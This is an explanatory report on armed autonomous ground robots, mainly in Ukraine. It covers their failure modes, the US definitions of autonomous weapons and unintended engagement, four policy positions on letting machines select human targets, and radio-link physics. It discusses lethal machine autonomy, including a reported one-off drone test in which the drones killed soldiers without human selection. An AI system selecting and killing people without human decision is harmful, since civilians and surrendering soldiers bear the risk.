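# How armed autonomous ground vehicles fail: lost recall, misidentification and unintended engagement

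## Armed ground robots and the ways they can fail

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon. Most of those now in combat are small tracked or wheeled machines with a machine gun or a grenade launcher on a motorised turret. A soldier some kilometres away drives the vehicle and fires the weapon while watching its video feed. Armies usually call them unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs, a term that also includes the far more numerous unarmed vehicles that haul ammunition and bring back the wounded.

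The Insider's *Robots in arms*, a survey of the machines fighting in Ukraine, traces the idea of armed ground robots from a Spanish radio-control device of 1903 through the Soviet teleoperated tanks of the 1930s to the Russian Uran-9, which went to Syria in the 2010s. Ukrainian industry delivered about 15,000 uncrewed ground vehicles to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Commanders use them wherever they can because Ukraine is short of infantry and small explosive drones have made it deadly to walk or drive anywhere near the front.

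A ground robot armed with a heavy machine gun can kill someone nobody meant to shoot when it fails, whereas the failure of a supply robot on the same chassis usually means the loss of the robot and its load.

### From the command link to the shot

A shot depends first on the command link, which carries the operator's orders to the vehicle and its pictures back. Ukrainian crews use radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, depending on the range and the terrain. Any of these can fail. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, recalls in the Modern War Institute article that his team's missions failed most often because buildings and ditches blocked the line of sight to the robot. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. When an armed robot loses its link in the same way, it leaves a loaded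 weapon where nobody can reach it.

The navigation system estimates the vehicle's position and heading. A rough estimate is enough for an operator who drives by camera. Firing a grenade launcher over a treeline requires a much more accurate one, because the operator cannot see the target and works from coordinates. The turrets described in Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) rely on four or five sensors, including compasses, gyroscopes and GPS antennas, and switch to other methods when they detect GPS jamming. The main concern is a small error that nobody notices. If the heading is off by two degrees, a grenade aimed at a point one kilometre away lands about 35 metres to the side (1,000 m × tan 2°), even if every other part of the machine works perfectly.

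The cameras and heat sensors also have problems, many of them simple. The Insider reports that three wounded soldiers being evacuated by a Ukrainian robot in winter wiped mud and ice off its camera on the way. An armed robot has no passengers to do that. Even clean cameras give a poor sense of depth. Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes inching his robot down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit.

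On the better-equipped turrets, software then looks for targets in the picture. The commander of NC13, a company of armed robots in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, who uses the call sign Makar, told Ukrainska Pravda that the crew sets a sector, the turret sweeps it automatically, and the software starts tracking and alerts the operator when it detects movement or a heat signature. The typical failure at this stage is an alert about the wrong person. A detector that works only on warmth and movement cannot tell an attacking rifleman from a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Civilians still live near the front, and the same brigade helped to bring out a 77-year-old woman by robot. In the village of Ternuvate, Russian soldiers came out of a building with their hands raised and lay down in front of a robot with a machine gun.

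In today's machines, the operator nearly always decides whether to fire. The operator can get this wrong by trusting a mistaken alert or misreading a bad picture. Starlink terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, which Rivero says makes for poor video.

The last components are the weapon and its safety interlocks. An interlock is a switch or circuit that blocks the trigger unless certain conditions are met, such as the operator having armed the gun. Ukrainian builders mount ordinary machine guns and add an electric trigger. A jammed round makes the robot useless until a person walks up and clears it, although some newer robots carry remote reloading gear. Vibration from driving and firing also loosens bolts and damages electronics, so crews inspect the vehicle after every mission. A damaged trigger circuit could fire the gun without a command, which interlocks are meant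 to prevent.

These problems also cause one another. A weak link blurs the picture the operator sees, so even a careful operator makes worse decisions.

### Who decides: the labels and the quarrel over them

The standard vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is easiest to follow with an example, in which a figure walks out of a treeline in front of a robot.

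Under remote operation, a person sees a figure on a screen, aims the gun and fires. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the software may find the figure, track it, point it out to the operator and even time the shot, but the operator has to select that particular target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select the figure and fire with no further human action. If a person is watching and can stop it, the weapon is operator-supervised, but it is still autonomous because it can fire without approval. The supervisor can prevent a shot only if there is enough time to intervene.

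A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that the operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, such as "any tank of this model" or, presumably, "any soldier in that wood", does not qualify. The labels apply to functions more than to whole vehicles, since one machine can have a chassis that a person drives by remote control and a gun that tracks by itself.

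People have argued over these words for more than a decade. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* contrasts the American definition with a British one from 2011, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". The British definition would cover only something close to a thinking machine. The American one is broader, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it includes weapons that armies have had in service for decades. Many diplomats prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" far too vague and proposes replacing it with "mindful".

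The debate over definitions intensified in 2026. In a July article for the law and policy site Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons", and that the existing definitions need an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a bigger change that would extend the definition to the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. It also notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that, so the 2023 wording may soon change.

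The label matters less than the heated argument over it suggests. According to Lawfare, the directive determines which weapons need an extra round of review before development, and does not ban any kind of weapon. To work out how a machine might fail, it is more useful to ask which steps in the chain the software performs and what a person can still see and stop.

### What counts as an unintended engagement

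The directive exists largely to prevent unintended engagements. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as "the use of force against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not intend American forces to target. The definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

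The first version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out in November 2012, was worded slightly differently. It referred to force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects, while the revision refers to force "against" them. It also mentioned only what "human operators" intended, and the revision added commanders.

Human Rights Watch objects to the change because it reads the old wording as covering any unintended harm and the new wording as covering only cases in which the weapon was used on the wrong target. Its example is a weapon that hurts civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure, without targeting the civilians themselves. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing for civil society groups that the purpose was to broaden the definition, so that anything the weapon targets outside its design counts as unintended.

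The text supports the official more than Human Rights Watch acknowledges. Both versions include the clause on unacceptable collateral damage, so the worst cases of the kind Human Rights Watch describes still count. The new wording also covers a burst fired at the wrong person that hits nobody, which the old wording missed. Recording such near misses is important for learning from failures. However, the new wording seems to exclude stray damage that commanders judge acceptable, which the 2012 wording, read literally, would have included. That omission matters, but it is narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests.

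The 2012 text also listed the causes of failure, and the list has barely changed since. It includes human error, problems in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and situations that nobody anticipated. The other items, about half the list, are enemy actions: cyber attacks, tampering with the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding the machine false signals), decoys and other countermeasures. In 2023 the Pentagon added that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not "never engaging targets". The directive sets corresponding testing requirements but gives no number for "acceptable".

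### Ukraine's machines in 2026

Ukraine's Defence Ministry publishes monthly counts of ground-robot missions, which have risen steeply. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives 7,511 for January 2026, 11,028 for April, 16,664 for June and 25,143 for August, with a total of 111,377 for the eight months. Some of the rise may come from better record-keeping, because since September 2025 units have earned points for documented supply runs and can spend them on new robots. But the number of units using the machines also grew, from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026 according to The Insider, so much of the growth must be real.

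Very little of this work is shooting, though the exact share is unclear. Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer in the Ukrainian army's unmanned systems command, told The Insider that 47 per cent of missions were supply and evacuation and about 25 per cent were engineering work such as laying mines. That leaves roughly 28 per cent for combat and "special" tasks, which would be about 3,900 of May's 14,059 missions. UNITED24 Media puts the total number of assaults by robots with gun turrets in the "dozens". The two figures can both be right if Rovensky's remainder consists mostly of reconnaissance, electronic warfare, defensive duty and robots that carry explosives into enemy positions and blow up with them. Neither source gives a count of missions on which a robot carried a gun, and without one nobody outside the ministry can work out how often such missions go wrong.

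The armed share of ground robots looks likely to grow. Ukrainian units are testing a cheap turret with two Kalashnikov rifles, Censor.NET reports in *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles*. Russia fields the Kuryer, a tracked robot with a machine gun or grenade launcher. Quality is uneven, and only five of 13 manufacturers passed when the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute ran a live-fire test of Ukrainian ground robots.

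### The robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days

In the best-known case of an armed ground robot in combat, NC13 says it used a Droid TW 12.7 to hold a village crossroads against repeated Russian attacks for 45 days, with no infantry at the position and no Ukrainian losses. The Droid TW 12.7 is a tracked vehicle made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid and carries a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun.

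A person fired the robot's gun. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian army's own news outlet, ArmyInform, reports that the operators controlled the robot from a shelter. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps said that aerial drones kept watch, detected movement and sent the information back in real time. Once somebody had confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, fired on it with the machine gun. The operator relied on the drones for much of the surveillance, so if fog or jamming had taken them away, only the view from a vehicle low to the ground would have been left.

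Accounts also conflict on how much of the 45 days the robot spent at its post. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) reports that it underwent maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Charter97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), which relays an interview that the commander gave to Business Insider, adds that a crew about four kilometres back did this work, and that extra batteries cut each stop from four hours to two. On those figures the robot was away for between 4 and 8 per cent of the time. But The Insider reports that operators sent it out every morning and brought it back every evening, and Khomenko's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* also describes daily duty cycles, which would mean it was absent every night. The difference matters to anyone who takes the case as evidence of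 how long such a machine can work unattended.

The dates conflict too. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* places the mission in December 2025, the corps spokesperson told Washington Technology it was "last summer", and the Atlantic Council gives "late 2025". December cannot be right, because Khomenko cites reports from 15 November that already describe the month-and-a-half mission as over. The corps released its video in December, which probably explains the mistake. If the mission lasted 45 days and was over by 15 November, it must have started by about 1 October. According to Business Insider, the company was formed only in September 2025. If so, the mission took place in autumn, starting in September and ending between mid-October and mid-November, unless the same soldiers began it before their company formally existed.

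Every version of the story comes from the people who ran the operation or built the robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* traces it to an interview that the unit's commander gave to DevDroid, the manufacturer, and the later accounts rely on the same commander or his corps. None of them cites an outside observer. The story is plausible, and the corps has shown video of the robot firing, but a few bursts on video cannot confirm 45 days of operation.

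### What the machine does by itself today

Software on the more advanced Ukrainian turrets already spots and tracks possible targets. It also calculates how far above and ahead of a moving target the barrel must point, given the distance, the ammunition and the wind. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a human still controls the firing, to avoid hitting friendly troops. Driving is less automated. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes ground robots as still mostly remotely operated, with autonomy confined to particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions that the system has identified.

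None of these functions chooses the target. A turret that tracks a man and computes the angle needed to hit him is at most semi-autonomous if a person decides to shoot him. This distinction is easily lost. The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes an AI system that "directly engaged enemy forces" in the Droid case. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and it contradicts the unit's own account, in which an operator was at the controls. Counts of autonomous attacks based on databases like this one will be too high.

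Makar told Ukrainska Pravda that the crew of a certain kind of grenade-launcher turret can set the boundaries of a wood, and that if infantry are moving there the turret will "independently engage targets" across the zone in a zigzag pattern. Taken literally, this is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, because the crew specifies a class of target, infantry in that wood, and nobody selects the individuals. The rest of his description suggests less autonomy. The turret stores 10 to 15 targets, the crew enters coordinates, and the zigzag sounds like a programmed sweep of fire over an area where a person has already concluded that there are enemy soldiers, which artillery has done for a century. It is unclear from the interview which interpretation is correct, and no test report or independent account of the turret in use has surfaced.

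There is no publicly verified case of a ground vehicle choosing and attacking a person by itself. Ukrainian officers insist that soldiers stay in control, and Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported the Droid operation, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill while children and elderly people still live in the areas where they fight. This is some evidence that no such attack has happened, but it is weaker than it sounds because footage of a robot firing looks the same whether a soldier or a program fired the weapon. Only the machine's logs would show the difference, and armies do not publish them.

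## Four views on how much the machine should decide alone

Operators still fire nearly every shot that ground robots take. People disagree about whether that should change, and most who have taken a side hold one of four views. Some want the vehicle to be autonomous enough to keep fighting when its link to the operator fails. Others want a person to decide every shot. Written US policy lets a machine select targets within limits of time, place and target type that testers have checked. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and a large group of states would never let a machine select people as targets.

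### More autonomy on board

A remote operator needs a link to the vehicle, and the enemy tries to cut it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* reports that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt radio, while a fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming but limits the robot's range and can snap. Jamming also tends to be heaviest where the fighting is heaviest, so a vehicle that cannot act without an operator is likely to fail just when the soldiers behind it need it. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, regards the ability to work under intense electronic warfare as the key to the rivalry with Russia. He says that the future belongs to autonomous systems, but that the goal is effectiveness and not 100 per cent autonomy.

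Even people who insist that a human decide when to fire can accept autonomous driving like that of the mission in that article's title. A National Guard regiment sent a ground robot nearly 20 kilometres with nobody driving it. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a 3D model of the terrain, and the robot used its cameras and sensors to recognise obstacles.

The best figures come from aerial drones. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers about software that steers a small explosive drone over the last stretch to its target, when the pilot's link often drops. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that hit rates rose with the software from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would need one or two. These are estimates from people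 who use or sell the software. CSIS found no system in use in Ukraine that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself, so its figures measure steering and do not measure how well a machine would choose targets.

Supporters also argue that a government able to take its soldiers out of danger has a moral obligation to do so, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Remote control already moves the gunner back from the gun, but Russian forces target the operators too, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Front-line units are down to 50 or 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full drone autonomy. The first step protects the operators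 but makes the control link even more important, which strengthens the case for full autonomy.

American planners put more weight on speed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without telling the public, a revised joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its article. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the planners envision a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They add that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

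If the "action" is an attack, an AI that initiates it under human monitoring is what Directive 3000.09 calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. "Action" could also cover milder steps, such as sending a drone for a second look. The doctrine applies to all US forces, and none of the passages Bloomberg quoted deals specifically with ground robots.

The planners also write that relying on AI exclusively raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which they do not supply. They say forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the argument that the machine should act first because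 people are too slow. If that is the reason, careful oversight will be the first thing forces abandon in a fast fight.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future, so both can be true. Institutions are moving toward that future. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

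In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on the way armies treat junior officers to explain how a commander could stay responsible for attacks that a machine starts. Under "mission command", a senior officer states the purpose of an operation, the outcome he wants and the risk he will accept, then trusts subordinates to make the local decisions. They argue that the demand for "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, and that "meaningful human command" would suit more capable machines better. They acknowledge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in part. One is mutual trust, which depends on competence at the assigned task. An officer earns that trust over years of training and service, and an army would need some comparable grounds for trusting an armed machine.

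### A person decides every shot

Mykola Zinkevych, the "Makar" of the earlier interviews, commands NC13, the company that says its robot held a crossroads for 45 days. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), he tells CNN that Ukraine should develop ground robots much faster and on a much larger scale, and that this year's goal is to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots. But he says "the final decision" to fire "must always be made by a human," because nobody can be sure that an AI will tell friend from foe or that it will not malfunction.

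That principle makes it more likely that his grenade-launcher turret only sweeps woods that soldiers have already decided to attack. If the turret does pick out men by itself, his company is letting the machine decide more than his principle allows.

Oleg Prots, a co-founder of DevDroid, which built the robot at the crossroads, gives a different reason. dev.ua's *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets* reports his view that full autonomy for the company's turrets would be no problem technically but would raise "a lot of legal conflicts". He asks who would be responsible if the turret shot a Ukrainian soldier. He wants the AI to give the operator all the information about the target, and the operator to fire the final shot. A manufacturer has an interest in describing the technology as easy, and he cites no tests. But his objection would apply even to a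 reliable turret, because if it killed one soldier by mistake in thousands of engagements, the army would still have no clear way to assign responsibility.

Another reason is that civilians still live where the robots fight. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) attributes this argument to an unnamed official. But the Defense One article it summarises, which Washington Technology also carried, attributes the argument to the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, so it should not be taken as government policy.

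Ukraine appears to have an official rule against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a report in New Scientist. The same report describes an exception, for which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer is the only source. The manufacturer said that about two years earlier, in a one-off test near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. If the account is accurate, Ukraine's restraint today comes more from policy than from any technical barrier, at least in the air.

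A person can decide when to fire without watching a screen all day. NV's *Ukraine's unmanned ground vehicles are reshaping the war* describes missions in which a robot sits still for two or three days and the operator relies on the turret's alerts. In one case from Ukraine's Security Service, three Russian soldiers appeared on a road that a robot was covering. The operator identified them and opened fire, killing one and pinning another down for half an hour until an explosive drone arrived.

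American commanders make the same promise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. In the same post, he praised AI tools for doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

Supporters of this view can accept that soldiers make mistakes. Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Ranger platoon that fought for 27 hours in the Afghan mountains in 2009, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, and the title refers to a mistake that people make as well as machines. A person who controls the trigger can hesitate, ask a question over the radio and answer for the result.

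The drawback is that the robot has to hold its fire when the link drops. Losing the robot itself is often tolerable. Small Wars Journal gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for the robot at the crossroads, and few officers would accept the wrongful killing of a villager to save it. The harm is much greater if the robot was covering infantry who relied on its gun.

A harder problem is that the human decision can become a formality. The Cipher Brief article describes safeguards that exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, the operator becomes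 a rubber stamp. Five seconds is still a low minimum, since it would let one person approve twelve attacks a minute.

### Autonomy within tested limits

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) annotates the January 2023 changes to the directive clause by clause. It is a good guide to the middle position, which permits a machine to select its own targets but restricts when and where it may do so and what it may target.

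The central clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons without bounds on both time and geography. A ground robot with a dead link cannot ask the operator for input, so it has to stop when it reaches those limits.

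Such limits might help by reducing the number of civilians the robot encounters, even if its software gets no better at recognising them. Suppose that an average of one civilian a day walks into the wood it is guarding, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is about 86 per cent during a 48-hour watch (1 − e⁻²), but about 8 per cent during a two-hour watch (1 − e^(−1/12)). Halving the area would help in a similar way if people were spread evenly across it. In practice, civilians may not arrive at random, and may all flee through the same wood in the same hour.

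The review a weapon needs also depends on its target. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development, and a similar group to approve them again before fielding. It waives this review for certain operator-supervised weapons aimed at "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. A waiver added in 2023 covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre reads it as letting the Pentagon put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle without the senior approval that the old text required. A ground robot could therefore carry a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself under an operator's supervision. The directive does not forbid letting the same gun select infantry as targets, but the army would need the full review first.

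Supporters of this approach can point out that militaries already use it. Scharre mentions the Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot air-defence system, both of which have modes with different degrees of autonomy. Supporters can also argue that blanket judgements about "AI" are of little use. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military system often fails to apply to another, and that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on the limits and context of its use than on the system itself. A machine gun that may fire only at drones above the treeline should be judged differently from one that may fire at anything warm.

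Much then depends on whether the limits hold and whether the tests are good. The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If the algorithms, the operating environment or the intended targets change substantially, the weapon needs approval again. But where the old text required testing to "ensure" that weapons behaved as expected, the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre describes as a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a machine will behave in a war.

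Scharre notes that the 2023 text also drops a condition that matters more for a robot out of contact. Under the old rules, a supervised autonomous weapon was exempt from senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it defended, so that someone could walk over and switch it off if it malfunctioned.

The policy's central phrase is vague too. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the American phrase alongside the British one, "appropriate human oversight", which leaves the same questions unanswered. The vagueness has some use, because a gun that shoots at missiles probably needs a different kind of supervision from one that shoots at people. But it also means that two officers could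 interpret the same sentence differently and deploy very different machines.

### No autonomous attacks on people

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war and works in conflict zones, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC urged states, in a statement on 21 November 2026, to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans. The ICRC would also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whatever they target. It asks for restrictions on the development and use of all others, such as a predictable weapon that fires only at missiles or military vehicles.

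Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic ask for much the same. They would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, and would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

The argument from unpredictability holds that the less a commander can foresee about what will set off an autonomous weapon, the less his decision to use it counts as a judgement about the people it hits. Unlike someone firing a rifle, who picks the person, the place and the moment, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon picks only a kind of target and an area. The weapon's sensor readings later determine whom it fires at, where and when. If a family walks into the area an hour after activation, nobody has decided whether to shoot at them.

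The second argument concerns the legal judgement behind an attack. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer with Human Rights Watch, says in the International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* that weighing the two takes more than a quantitative calculation, because commanders apply legal and moral norms and their own experience to the specific situation. She adds that holding an operator responsible for what an autonomous robot did could be "legally challenging and arguably unfair", and that it is hard to say who else should be, since programmers, manufacturers and officers are all involved. Prots, who works in the arms industry, raises the same difficulty.

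Defenders of bounded autonomy reply that the commander makes the judgement in advance, when he chooses the area, the hours and the type of target, much as he does before an artillery barrage. Human Rights Watch's position is strongest where circumstances change quickly. A soldier who was a lawful target when the robot went out may since have dropped his rifle and put his hands up, which makes him *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and protected from attack. The two camps disagree about how long a human judgement stays valid, and the answer surely differs between an empty minefield at night and a village street at noon.

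A rule that lets weapons target objects but not people has its own problems. Vehicles have drivers, so a weapon that targets only trucks will still kill people, and the ICRC's position depends heavily on the word "directly". In Ukraine, a small tracked vehicle crossing a field may be evacuating the wounded.

Many governments hold this view. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations before a UN conference in November 2026, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one. This is surprising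 because Ukraine's defence minister is aiming for full drone autonomy, but it makes more sense if Ukraine expects a treaty to restrict the final decision to kill and not navigation or guidance.

Some opponents of fully autonomous weapons agree only for now, because they object for different reasons. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let it use the company's products for such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Anthropic argues, according to Bloomberg, that the technology is not yet reliable enough. Better technology could answer that objection, but not the claim that a machine should never select a person to kill, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, makes when he calls such weapons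 "morally repugnant".

### Where the views part

The four views differ most clearly when the same robot faces three situations. The table applies each view as its holders state it, though few of them have addressed these exact cases.

| View | A person appears, link working | A person appears, link down | An explosive drone attacks the robot, link down |
|---|---|---|---|
| More autonomy on board | The machine may fire while someone monitors it | The machine may fire | The machine may fire |
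| A person decides every shot | The operator decides | The robot holds fire | The robot holds fire |
| Autonomy within tested limits | The machine may fire if it has senior approval for such targets | The same, until it reaches its limits | The machine may fire, but it needs senior approval because nobody is supervising |
| No autonomous attacks on people | The operator decides | The robot holds fire | The machine may fire, under restrictions |

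Against people, the machine would behave the same way under the second and fourth views. These views differ over the drone, where requiring a human decision for each shot is stricter than anything the ICRC proposes. The first and third views can both lead to a machine shooting a person on its own, but they differ on how much proof an army needs beforehand.

Part of this quarrel is moral, and no experiment will settle it. A good deal of it, however, turns on four questions of fact.

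The case for more autonomy is strong if vehicles lose contact often and for long periods, and if stopping gets soldiers killed. It is much weaker if a vehicle that loses contact can hold its fire and wait, or drive itself home, without much harm.

Zinkevych doubts that software can tell friend from foe. An army that lets a machine select infantry as targets is relying on software to do this in mud and smoke, when some of the people in view may be surrendering. Human Rights Watch would still want a ban even if the software were excellent, but it would lose some of its allies.

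The April doctrine relies on a human monitor to stop a bad attack, and Prots relies on an operator who gets his information from the AI. Both assume that a person who usually sees the machine get things right will notice a mistake in time to act.

The last question is whether testing can find rare faults before an enemy exploits them or they harm a civilian. Bounded autonomy depends on this more than the other views do, because its limits are only as reliable as the trials that support them.

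## Why ground vehicles lose their link

The case for letting a robot fight on its own depends partly on how often it loses contact with its operator. Radio control is harder for a ground vehicle than for an aerial drone. Hills, buildings and trees block the signal between the vehicle and its operator, while a drone can fly above most of them. Even on open ground, a vehicle has a weaker signal because its antenna is low.

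### The cost of a low antenna

Engineers often estimate radio range over flat ground with the two-ray model, in which the signal reaches the receiver both directly and by bouncing off the ground. At long range the two paths are almost equally long, but the bounce inverts the reflected wave, so the two waves nearly cancel. Raising either antenna increases the difference between the path lengths, so less of the signal cancels.

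Rhattoy and Zatni (2012), in *The impact of propagation environment and traffic load*, give the usual long-range approximation. For a given transmitter power and pair of antennas:

received power ∝ (transmitter height × receiver height)² / distance⁴

In empty space, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. Here it leaves a sixteenth.

If a crew lowers the vehicle's antenna from 2 metres to 0.5 metres, perhaps to make it harder to spot, and leaves the operator's antenna alone, the received power falls to a sixteenth. That is a loss of about 12 decibels (10 × log₁₀ 16), where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. Because received power falls with the fourth power of distance, the vehicle has to be half as far away to restore the original signal strength, so a maximum range of 4 kilometres shrinks to 2 kilometres.

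In the same model, drones receive a stronger signal because they are higher up. The fourth-power law applies only beyond a "crossover distance", which Rhattoy and Zatni calculate as 4π times the two antenna heights divided by the wavelength. With an operator's antenna 5 metres up and a 2.4 GHz signal (wavelength 12.5 centimetres), the crossover for a drone flying at 100 metres is about 50 kilometres away, so at any shorter distance the drone gets roughly the signal it would get in empty space. For a vehicle with an antenna half a metre above the ground, the crossover is only about 250 metres away. At 2 kilometres, the vehicle receives about one sixty-third of the power that the drone does, even with no hills or trees in the way.

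### Where the formula stops working

At distances shorter than the crossover, the two waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the vehicle moves, so the signal rises and falls. The crossover is more a broad zone than a sharp line. *Universal Path Gain Laws for Common Wireless Communication Environments* (2021) puts it at 4 times the product of the antenna heights, divided by the wavelength, which is about a third as far away.

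According to *Realistic and Efficient Channel Modeling for Vehicular Networks* (2014), a 10-centimetre difference in either antenna's height significantly changes how the waves combine. The vehicle's roof, the position of the antenna and the roughness of the road also alter the reflection. A robot rocking over shell craters changes several of these at once. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the trend over a long drive than the signal at any particular second.

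Obstacles are a bigger problem. The two-ray pattern depends on a clear path, and in the 26 GHz measurements of *The Impact of Blocking Cars on Pathloss Within a Platoon* (2021) it disappeared once cars stood between the antennas. *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) summarises simulations by Saboor and colleagues in which trees and similar obstacles in a city added a roughly fixed loss to links between air and ground, without making the signal fade any faster with distance. Both results are for frequencies more than ten times higher than in the example above, so the exact losses would be different for an ordinary control radio.

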